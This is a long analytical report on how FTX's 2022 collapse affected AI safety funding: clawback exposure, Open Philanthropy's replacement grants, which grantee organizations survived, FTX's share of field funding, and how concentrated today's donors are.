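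A grantee in New Zealand noted that the time limit for claims there is six years, so a claim over a 2022 grant could remain possible until 2028. The grantee also thought New Zealand law offered better defences.

The risk is probably greatest for foreign organizations with large grants, because only a large grant would justify the cost of a foreign lawsuit. ALTER, the Israeli group with $520,000 in listed awards, had more reason to consult a local lawyer than a student with a summer stipend did.

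### How far FTX's customers have been repaid

In early 2024 the estate told the court that it aimed to repay customers in full, and some lawyers thought this would weaken its claims against people who had received FTX money. *FTX expects to return all customer money; clawbacks may go away* (MikhailSamin, 2024) quotes *New York Times* reporting on the reasons. Many of the claims depended on FTX having been insolvent, which is harder to argue if every creditor gets paid. Pursuing claims that didn't involve fraud would also have little financial purpose.

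Even so, the estate collected from GiveWell and sued CFAR within four months, and it filed the 23 lawsuits after the court had approved its repayment plan. It had described full repayment as an objective, not a guarantee, so in early 2024 it still had a reason to collect whatever it could. A claim based on actual fraud also doesn't require insolvency.

The Delaware Bankruptcy Court approved FTX's Chapter 11 plan in its *Order confirming Chapter 11 plan* (2024), filed on 8 October 2024. FTX paid creditors about $7 billion in a first round in February 2025 and about $5 billion in a second in May, according to Crypto Craft's *After Returning Billions Last Year, FTX Starts Another Creditor Payout Round* (2026). A third round of $1.6 billion, according to Bitcoin News' *Third Time, Still Paying*, brought the total to about $13.6 billion. A fourth round began on 31 March 2026.

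Creditors were expected to recover 54 to 120 percent of their claims, so "repaid in full" isn't accurate for everyone. The plan values a customer's claim at the dollar price of their coins at the time of the bankruptcy. A 120 percent recovery therefore won't buy back a coin that has since tripled in price, but it will buy more than two of a coin that has halved.

The charities' repayments made almost no difference to these results. Effective Ventures, GiveWell and Lightcone together paid the estate about $29 million. Even if all of it reached creditors, it made up only about 0.2 percent of what they received in the first three rounds.

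Customers may get more money from lawsuits outside the bankruptcy. In May 2026 the law firm Fenwick & West agreed to pay $54 million to people who had lost money through FTX, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fenwick & West to Pay $54 Million in FTX Collapse Settlement* (2026). The accounting firm Prager Metis agreed to pay almost $11.8 million, and Udonis Haslem, a former basketball player whom customers accused of promoting the exchange, agreed to pay $420,000. All three settlements needed a judge's approval.

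## Who replaced the money, and which organizations survived

Several AI safety groups that had taken FTX money survived after FTX collapsed in November 2022. Where the records are good, the new money usually came from Open Philanthropy, so some groups may have survived by replacing one large donor with another.

### Emergency funding

Within days of the bankruptcy, Nonlinear (2022) offered other Future Fund grantees bridge funding of less than $10,000 each, through a form that took under ten minutes. One FTX regrant had paid a researcher $50,000 for six months, so $10,000 would have replaced about five weeks of that person's income. Nonlinear also had an FTX award and hadn't decided whether it could ethically or legally spend it, so its staff and individual donors provided the emergency money. Its budget was small, and it later closed applications and sent people to larger funders.

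Open Philanthropy was the main funder to replace the money. In November 2022, its *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* invited Future Fund grantees to apply if they worked on biological risk, AI risk or building the EA community around those risks. They could apply if FTX hadn't paid them, if they wanted to set money aside for its creditors, or if the collapse had disrupted their funding in some other way. One applicant reported that they only had to submit the material they had already sent to FTX, so applying took little time.

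Open Philanthropy planned to judge these applications by the same standard as its other grants for the long-term future, and did not guarantee anyone money. It warned that a sizeable fraction might fail because the standard was about to rise, but promised to give some weight to stability because the loss had been sudden. It had also just paused most new commitments in these fields, except for urgent grants that seemed very likely to meet the new standard. It let donors of $100,000 or more either contribute to the effort or have suitable applications forwarded to them.

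A commenter asked whether Open Philanthropy would also cover any money that grantees had to return to the FTX estate. A staff member said it didn't expect to, though doing so might have cost little and spared people from freezing grants they would never have to repay. Another commenter pointed out that people with insurance can be more likely to be sued. The estate would similarly have had more reason to pursue a small nonprofit if Open Philanthropy had promised to pay. The same commenter suggested helping grantees who felt a moral duty to return money, perhaps by matching what they returned from their own funds.

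It is hard to say how much the emergency programme paid out. Alexander Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* lists it among Open Philanthropy's highlights of the year but gives no sum. A reader asked about the total five months after the call and got no answer. The work was substantial, though. In *New roles on my team*, Ajeya Cotra (2023) wrote that she started making grants for Open Philanthropy in October 2022, quickly ended up working full-time on "FTXFF bailout grants", and returned to a more normal job around late January.

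### Which grants replaced FTX money

Open Philanthropy explicitly linked two of its known awards to the FTX collapse. It gave the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years for Tom Goldstein's research on how neural networks generalize to cases they did not see in training, and it gave a total of $753,162 to individual FTX grantees who were changing careers. The two total about $1.1 million. The full amount was higher, because this figure excludes emergency grants to organizations, which Open Philanthropy recorded separately.

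For the other likely replacements, the evidence is a matter of timing, amount and purpose.

| Recipient | FTX money | Open Philanthropy money | Evidence of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Goldstein's group | Amount unknown | $350,000 | Explicit |
| Individuals changing careers | Amount unknown | $753,162 | Explicit |
| ARC | $1.25 million, which it returned less expenses | $1.25 million | Strong |
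| CAIS | At least $6.5 million | $5.16 million and $1.43 million | Fairly strong |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | $250,000 announced | About $50,000 | Same purpose |
| Apart Research | $95,000 announced | $89,000 | Similar amount, different purpose |

Open Philanthropy's November 2022 grant to ARC was very likely meant to replace the FTX money. It was exactly the same size as the FTX grant and came in the month FTX collapsed, and ARC had said that other supporters were happy to replace the money. Open Philanthropy did not mention FTX and described the grant as following its support that March, but the March grant was only $265,000.

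CAIS received much more, a $5.16 million grant that Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* dates to November 2022. The grant would have covered nearly five years of spending at CAIS's 2022 rate, far more than a new organization needs to get through an emergency. The size makes more sense if Open Philanthropy expected CAIS to give up its FTX money or wanted it to grow quickly.

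Open Philanthropy's smaller grant to CAIS is better evidence that it replaced FTX money. The grant provided $1.433 million for CAIS's philosophy fellowship, a workshop on adversarial robustness (how well AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them) and prizes for competitions at NeurIPS 2022. CAIS was already running a philosophy fellowship and NeurIPS events in 2022, when nearly all of its income came from FTX, so Open Philanthropy probably took over costs that FTX would otherwise have covered.

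The two grants total $6.59 million, close to the $6.5 million from FTX. The similarity may be a coincidence, because FTX gave its figure only as a minimum.

Open Philanthropy's support for CAIS then continued for about a year. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* records a grant of $4.03 million in April 2023. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety exit grant October 2023* records another $1.87 million, enough for roughly one more year of operations. An exit grant is a funder's last payment to an organization it has decided to stop supporting. The four grants total $12.5 million, nearly twice what CAIS is known to have received from FTX.

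CAIS lost its second main donor soon after its first, though this time it had a year to prepare. It was still publishing research in 2025, after the exit grant should have run out, which suggests that it had found other donors or built up savings. Some of those savings could have been FTX money, because it is not publicly known whether CAIS had to repay the estate.

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks at which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Open Philanthropy gave it $50,000, a fifth of the announced FTX regrant, but the contest may not have needed the rest. FTX could have paid part of its grant before the collapse, and the contest had to pay out only the prizes its judges awarded.

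It is less clear whether Open Philanthropy replaced Apart's FTX money. Open Philanthropy gave Apart $89,000 in December 2022 for hackathons, short events at which teams work on research problems. The FTX regrant was for founding the organization, so the Open Philanthropy grant may have been for a new project.

In November 2022 Open Philanthropy awarded AI Safety Support $1.54 million, almost eight times its listed FTX grant. But this money was for SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, so it did not replace the funding FTX had agreed to give for coaching and events.

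Open Philanthropy replaced at least $9 million if all the awards in the table were replacements, or $1.1 million if only the two explicitly described as replacements were. Most of the difference is the money for CAIS.

### A higher bar

Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, explained the new standard in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023). His staff ranked nearly all the grants they had made for the long-term future in the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX's funders had made. They divided the list into tiers and calculated the cost of funding everything above each one. They decided to fund grants in tier 4 or better, and those in tier 5 under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate.

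About 40 percent of Open Philanthropy's own recent grant money would have reached tier 4, and 70 percent would have reached tier 5. Karnofsky thought it reasonable to estimate that 55 percent would still qualify. FTX grantees who applied to Open Philanthropy for replacement funding therefore faced a standard that, by his estimate, excluded 45 percent of its own recent grant money. Karnofsky did not say how the FTX grants had ranked. He stressed that the excluded grants were not bad, and he expected total spending in these fields to stay level or rise.

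Readers asked him to publish the whole list so that other funders could fill the gaps. Others replied that people would mistake a rating of one grant for a rating of the whole organization. Habryka said he was happy for Lightcone to be on such a list.

Smaller applicants often depended on the Long-Term Future Fund. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *April 2023* that the fund had raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022 because less money was available for long-term work overall. Under the new standard, it would have turned down 28 percent of the grants it had made earlier that year. It later put on hold roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants that met the new standard, because it was unsure how much money it could raise.

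If the fund received the same mix of applications as in early 2022, then for every 100 it would have funded at that time, it would now reject about 28, put about 29 on hold, and fund about 43 promptly. The hold was temporary, and Bergal and colleagues expected to make several of the delayed grants after raising more money. But a researcher who needed income might have had to take another job before then.

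The fund was short of money partly because applications had increased. It received an average of 69 applications a month in 2022 and 90 a month in the first part of 2023. Some of the increase may have come from people who had lost FTX money, though interest in AI risk was also growing. By July 2023 the fund had $993,000 in reserve, about one month's spending. It was trying to become less dependent on Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45 percent of its money in 2022. But for the next six months it would rely on Open Philanthropy to match small donors' gifts two to one, up to $3.5 million in total.

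In the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund report, one person said they had applied to the fund at the end of April, emailed twice over four months and received no reply. The fund apologized for missing the emails.

Habryka, who also managed grants for the fund, wrote in the report that an "enormous number of good projects" could no longer afford their previous stipends. He wondered whether the fund should pay people less to better withstand a sudden loss of money, even if some talented researchers left. He was unsure, because the growing attention to AI risk might bring in new donors.

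The Future Fund's collapse left fewer people who could approve grants, as well as less money. The fund had let more than 100 regrantors find projects, mostly through people they knew. At Open Philanthropy, Cotra was the only person working mainly on technical AI safety until October 2023, though colleagues on other teams sometimes funded such work. She had not had time to open an application form or get to know academics who might move into the field. From January to October 2023, she recommended about $25 million in grants, many of them to groups founded in 2021 or later. New organizations could therefore still get money, but if Cotra had never heard of a founder, few other people could approve a grant.

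### Grantees who went without

People counting on unpaid grants were in the worst position. The American Bankruptcy Institute, summarizing a Reuters report, said FTX had announced more than $13 million in grants to university-linked research, including over $100,000 each to at least 20 researchers.

Salaried professors could usually postpone a project or hire fewer assistants, but Korbinian Kettnaker, the Cambridge doctoral student, had no salary to fall back on and had to leave. University researchers could also apply to the US National Science Foundation, which had $20 million for AI safety research, but its first deadline was not until May 2023.

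AI Safety Camp is the clearest case of an organization that cut its plans. It would count as a success in a list of surviving organizations because it ran another edition, but it had lost one of its three organizers and the other two were working unpaid.

The career-transition grants are also a sign that some projects ended. A replacement grant for changing careers supports the person but not the work FTX had funded.

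### What became of the organizations

The table follows the main recipients as far as their later history is known. Those marked "new" are young safety organizations.

| Organization | What happened after the collapse | Later funders |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS (new) | Active in 2025 | Open Philanthropy until its exit grant, then unclear |
| ARC (new) | Active; its model-testing team became a separate nonprofit, METR | Open Philanthropy and others |
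| Apart Research (new) | Active in 2025 | Open Philanthropy at first, then unclear |
| FAR AI (new), linked to the Inverse Scaling Prize | Active and much larger in 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, and apparently Open Philanthropy |
| AI Safety Support and ALTER (both new) | Unclear | Open Philanthropy for AI Safety Support's SERI MATS grant; otherwise unclear |
| Legal Priorities Project | Renamed the Institute for Law & AI | Unclear |
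| Nonlinear and EffiSciences | Unclear | Unclear |
| Ought | Moved Elicit into a separate company in 2023 | Investors and paying users |
| Lightcone | Active at the end of 2025 | Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and individual donors |

FAR AI is a research nonprofit founded in 2022. The table includes it because Open Philanthropy listed its Inverse Scaling Prize grant under FAR AI's name, though the FTX regrant may not have passed through FAR AI's accounts. Longterm Wiki's *General Support*, part of a database of grants, lists $625,000 in general support for FAR AI in December 2022 and another $460,000 in July 2023. Grants of $6.7 million and $29 million followed in April and September 2025. The titles of these grants suggest they came from Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki also records $1.1 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

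FAR AI's growth, including a $29 million grant in 2025, shows how much money a young safety group could eventually attract after FTX collapsed. It shows less about whether new groups could raise enough in the winter of 2022 to survive the next few months, because funding in 2025 came too late for any group that ran out of money in 2023.

An organization whose name has disappeared did not necessarily fail. The Legal Priorities Project changed its name, so someone searching for the old one might conclude that it had closed. Ought stopped building its main product, but the product survived under a company that could raise money by charging users and selling shares. Few research groups could have done the same, since most had nothing to sell.

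Losing FTX money was hard on Lightcone even though it had other donors. Lightcone survived, but probably not because of emergency funding. Open Philanthropy had awarded it $4.5 million in September 2022, two months before the collapse, but turned down its later request for help.

### Why survival is a weak test

Grants also became harder to get for organizations that had never taken FTX money, so they are not an unaffected comparison group. According to Berger, Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value during 2022, mainly because the stock market fell. It would have had to be more selective even if FTX had stayed in business. Organizations without FTX money therefore faced stricter selection, and they also had to compete with former FTX grantees for the same grants.

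Redwood Research lost nearly all of its income in 2024, but FTX was not among its listed donors. If it had been, people might easily have blamed FTX's collapse for the loss.

Other changes made it easier for organizations to survive. Public interest in AI risk rose sharply in 2023, and Open Philanthropy spent considerably more on technical AI safety in 2022 and 2023 than in the years before. A group that would otherwise have closed may have survived because new donors arrived in time. In that case, its survival is weak evidence of whether it could have managed without FTX in 2022.

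The records also cover surviving projects better than abandoned ones. An active nonprofit publishes research, files tax returns and asks for donations, while someone who leaves a six-month project for a job in industry may leave no record. Even successful applicants can be hard to trace, because 52 of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees in 2022 and early 2023 asked it not to publish reports on their grants. The smallest FTX grants, to students and independent researchers, are therefore the hardest to trace, though these recipients were among the least likely to have savings or a second donor.

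Payment dates would allow a fairer comparison. Some grantees received an instalment in October 2022, while others expected theirs in December and got nothing. If the schedule had little to do with the quality of their work, the two groups would differ mainly in whether the money had arrived. A researcher could compare how many in each group were still doing the same work a year later. The comparison would still need care, because the grantees who had been paid also had to worry about giving the money back.

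## How large FTX was among all funders of AI safety

FTX probably supplied between a fifth and a third of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2022. The range is wide because nobody has a full record of the payments, and the people who add up the field's funding disagree about what to count.

### Counting FTX's money

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* adds up grants from the databases of Open Philanthropy and other large funders. It covers research on extreme risks from advanced AI and leaves out topics such as privacy and disinformation. It estimates that the Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety from February to August 2022. The Fund had reported $20 million by mid-June.

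The $32 million estimate is hard to reproduce. The AI regrants on the Fund's public lists came to about $7.5 million and the open call's AI awards to about $5 million, so it probably includes related work or awards from a later version of the lists. It also counts awards, so it would be too high if FTX never paid many of them.

The estimate may be too low for a different reason. It excludes everything after 1 August, on the grounds that recipients had to return many donations made in the last three months before the bankruptcy. This seems to apply to gifts a 90-day limit meant for preferences (payments that favor some creditors over others), so August is not a meaningful dividing line. The July lists also left out CAIS and ARC. Adding their $7.75 million brings the total to about $40 million, a reasonable upper figure for the Fund and the wider FTX Foundation.

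The best-known number is far larger. The *New York Times* article *How the Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's Crypto Empire Has Disrupted A.I* (December 2022) reported that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had put more than $530 million toward addressing the dangers of AI. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, which summarizes the newspaper's count, describes it as money given or promised to over 70 AI-related organizations. FTX's purchase of Anthropic shares accounts for $500 million of it, or 94 percent. The other organizations together received or were promised about $30 million, close to the $32 million in the overview.

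The calculations below leave out FTX's investment in Anthropic because FTX expected a financial return and a young nonprofit could not apply for any of the money. Some of it could arguably count, since Anthropic does safety research. *Sam Bankman-Fried May Be The Best Venture Capitalist In Prison History* (2026) points out that the company had no revenue and no public product when FTX invested, so it needed investors to pay for everything. The overview estimated that 10 to 40 of Anthropic's 164 employees worked on safety. If FTX's money was spread in the same proportion, between $30 million and $122 million of it went to safety research over several years, which could be more than all of FTX's AI safety grants.

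### FTX's share of 2022 funding

Spending in 2023 and 2024 gives a rough estimate of what funders other than FTX gave in 2022. According to the overview, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund spent about $30 million. The Long-Term Future Fund spent $4.3 million, but roughly half of its money came from Open Philanthropy, so it added only about $2 million. Together, the three funds gave about $78 million. The 2024 total, calculated the same way, was about $79 million, with more from Open Philanthropy and less from Tallinn's fund.

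Other funders may have given less in 2022 than in 2023, because the field was growing. Funding rose by an average of $13 million a year, according to the overview, which would put the three funds at about $65 million in 2022. Using the 2023 figures, a wider count that included $32 million for safety research inside AI companies and about $3 million from universities and individual donors would total $113 million.

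| FTX money | Everyone else | Calculation | FTX's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $113 million, including company research | 20 ÷ 133 | 15% |
| $20 million | $78 million | 20 ÷ 98 | 20% |
| $32 million | $78 million | 32 ÷ 110 | 29% |
| $32 million | $65 million | 32 ÷ 97 | 33% |
| $40 million | $65 million | 40 ÷ 105 | 38% |

The 15 percent figure includes company researchers' salaries as funding, which makes sense for measuring the field's total effort but not for judging a nonprofit's funding options. The 38 percent figure assumes that FTX paid every award and that other donors gave relatively little. If FTX had paid only three quarters of the $32 million and other donors had given $78 million, its share would have been 24 percent.

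Estimates for all work on humanity's long-term future give a similar answer. *FTX Future Fund and Longtermism* expected Open Philanthropy's total giving to reach about $1 billion by 2022 or 2023, with a fifth of it, $200 million, going to such work. It expected other donors to add a fifth as much, $40 million, and the Future Fund to give $100 million, which would make FTX's share 29 percent. Open Philanthropy's assets soon shrank, however, and FTX's commitments passed $160 million. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* guessed that 50 to 80 percent of those commitments were for the long-term future, which would make FTX's share 25 to 35 percent if everyone else gave the forecast $240 million.

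FTX made up a larger share of the funding people expected in later years. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* estimated that the wealth available to effective altruism peaked at close to $50 billion. Forbes valued Bankman-Fried's fortune at $24 billion in mid-2022, nearly half that amount. A founder deciding that summer whether to start an organization could reasonably have cared more about the $24 billion than about the Future Fund's first $20 million for AI.

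### Who pays for AI safety now

The field is larger today, but one funder supplies more than half of the money in the available counts. The table combines a 2024 count, posted in the comments on the overview, with the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of funders. The percentages are calculated from the figures in these two sources.

| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
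| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | $64 million (57%) | $400 million (72%) | $1 billion (56%) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13 million (12%) | $35 million (6%) | $30 million (2%) |
| Longview Philanthropy | Not counted | $60 million (11%) | $350 million (20%) |
| OpenAI Foundation | Not counted | $0 | $250 million (14%) |
| All others listed | $34 million (31%) | $59 million (11%) | $150 million (8%) |
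| Total | $111 million | $554 million | $1.78 billion |

Part of the jump from 2024 to 2025 comes from a change in what people counted. Longview mostly advises other donors, so its row includes money it directed as well as money it owned. Some grants appear twice because one funder gave money to another. The $400 million for Coefficient Giving covers only its public grants, and a commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* said its database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Its real share could therefore be higher than 72 percent.

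The 2026 column is less reliable because much of it is guesswork. The bulletin estimated Longview's $350 million by doubling Longview's growth in the first half of the year. Earlier forecasts were too high. Another commenter on the overview had projected that in 2024 Open Philanthropy would give $80 million and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also makes grants, would give $30 million. The later count put them at $63.6 million and $5 million, respectively.

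Governments fund a small share of the grants counted here. The US National Science Foundation's programme supplied $10 million in 2024, or 9 percent, though Open Philanthropy had contributed a quarter of its two-year budget. The UK government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in 2023, and its AI Security Institute has since offered seed grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting society against AI risks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Neither sum is in the table, and government spending on in-house experts does not necessarily give new nonprofits another place to apply.

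AI companies supplied about 12 percent of the 2024 total through OpenAI's research grants and an industry-backed safety fund. The OpenAI Foundation could make company-linked money much more important. The foundation, which owns 26 percent of OpenAI, disbursed $7.6 million in 2024 and plans to give at least $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Safety researchers whose work involves criticizing OpenAI may hesitate to rely on the foundation's money.

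FTX's $32 million would have been about 6 percent of the 2025 funding in the table. Losing a donor of that size today would not change the total much. Losing Coefficient Giving would hurt the field far more than losing FTX did.

### New organizations depended on one donor

A donor can provide a small share of a field's funding and still be essential to its newest organizations. Suppose ten old groups and ten new ones together spend $100 million a year, and one donor supplies $20 million of it, all to new groups with no other income. If that donor goes bankrupt, the field loses a fifth of its money and possibly half its organizations.

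CAIS is one example, with about 98 percent of its first year's income coming from FTX. Apart Research may be another, since its grant paid for its founding. The Future Fund's regrantors also offered a quick way to get a small grant approved, which older funders lacked. Fortune (2022) warned within days of the bankruptcy that the collapse could endanger important safety research. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* was more hopeful about replacement donors but said many grantees faced an uncertain future.

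Open Philanthropy later replaced some of the money, which is consistent with this view, because an organization that needed a rescue had depended on the funder that stopped paying. Accounts from the smaller grantees would be better evidence against the view if they showed that most of them, like ARC, could have paid for their work without FTX. Evidence that most had turned down comparable offers from other donors would also count against it, because they would then have chosen FTX without needing it.

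FTX's share of the money going to new organizations is the relevant number for the field as a whole. It could have been well above a third, but nobody appears to have calculated it.

### New organizations depended on a small circle of donors

Grantees may have depended less on any single donor than on a group of funders who knew one another and shared ideas about which work was worth funding. Beckstead had come to the Future Fund from Open Philanthropy, which later made large grants to CAIS and ARC. An organization that lost its main donor could survive if another funder in the group already believed in its work.

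Counting funders can understate how concentrated the money is. Five new grantmaking bodies started in 2023, which *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* describes as a year of significant change, and four of them focused on AI or the long-term future. But Tallinn was the main funder of the first round at one of them, Lightspeed Grants. In 2026 Habryka announced another fund, Lightcone Commons, with initial money from Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, also provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. A researcher who can apply to several funders may therefore still be relying on two fortunes, Tallinn's and that of Moskovitz and Tuna.

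Coefficient Giving has tried to attract other donors. Forbes India's *Change agents* reported more than $200 million in outside commitments to Coefficient Giving's initiatives in 2025, which helped start funds for reducing lead exposure and for economic growth. These commitments make the organization less dependent on one couple but do little for its AI grantees.

This reading assumes the donors were willing to replace one another, and sometimes they weren't. Open Philanthropy refused to replace Lightcone's and AI Safety Camp's funding. But after Open Philanthropy stopped funding CAIS, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave CAIS $1.1 million. That supports the idea that linked donors can replace one another, but it also shows that they make different decisions. One of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders estimated that organizations had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times higher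 than others did if they worked in areas Good Ventures had stopped funding.

This interpretation would be weaker if most former FTX grantees had found their next funding from universities, governments or donors with no ties to effective altruism, or if a grantee's chances with one funder in the circle were mostly unrelated to its chances with another. Comparing the results of applications to several funders would test the second possibility, but funders rarely publish the applications they reject.

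Having several donors protects the field only if their fortunes don't fall together. FTX's money came from cryptocurrency and Moskovitz's mainly from Facebook, so Open Philanthropy could still make grants after FTX failed, even though its assets had shrunk. Future donors' fortunes may be less varied. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* valued the Anthropic founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their shares at $112 billion when the company went public in November 2026. Many employees couldn't sell most of their shares until the following spring, and much of the money may go to other causes.

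Some of these donors already have ties to existing safety funders. *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy* (Spear's) notes that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving. Tuna and Moskovitz have put their own Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million in late 2025, in a nonprofit vehicle. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Her example is Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving and investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents. If AI shares crashed, several safety funders could become poorer at once.

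### FTX briefly added to funding that already existed

The Future Fund made grants for less than nine months. The Long-Term Future Fund had been making grants since 2017 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019, and Open Philanthropy was already a major funder. These three funders together gave about $78 million to AI safety in the year after the collapse, more than twice the overview's estimate for the Future Fund. On this view, FTX made 2022 an unusually well-funded year, and after it collapsed the field returned to roughly the path it was already on.

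The Future Fund's staff thought other donors would have funded the best of their staff-led grants anyway. But only one staff-led award was for AI. Most AI awards were regrants, which the staff hoped would reach projects they would not have found themselves, so their view is weaker evidence that other donors would have funded young safety organizations.

If FTX's money was a temporary addition, total funding should have fallen when it ended, so a fall after 2022 would not by itself refute this reading. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* found that longtermist grants in that dataset were 13 percent lower in 2024 than in 2022. If the 2022 figure includes the Future Fund, other donors had made up part of the loss by 2024, though not necessarily for the same organizations.

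Evidence that other donors held back because FTX was paying would be more damaging. Suppose Open Philanthropy had planned to give a new group $1 million in 2022 but gave the money to someone else after FTX stepped in. FTX's grant would then have replaced the planned funding, and FTX's collapse would have left the group worse off than if FTX had never offered, even though the field could have received just as much money either way.
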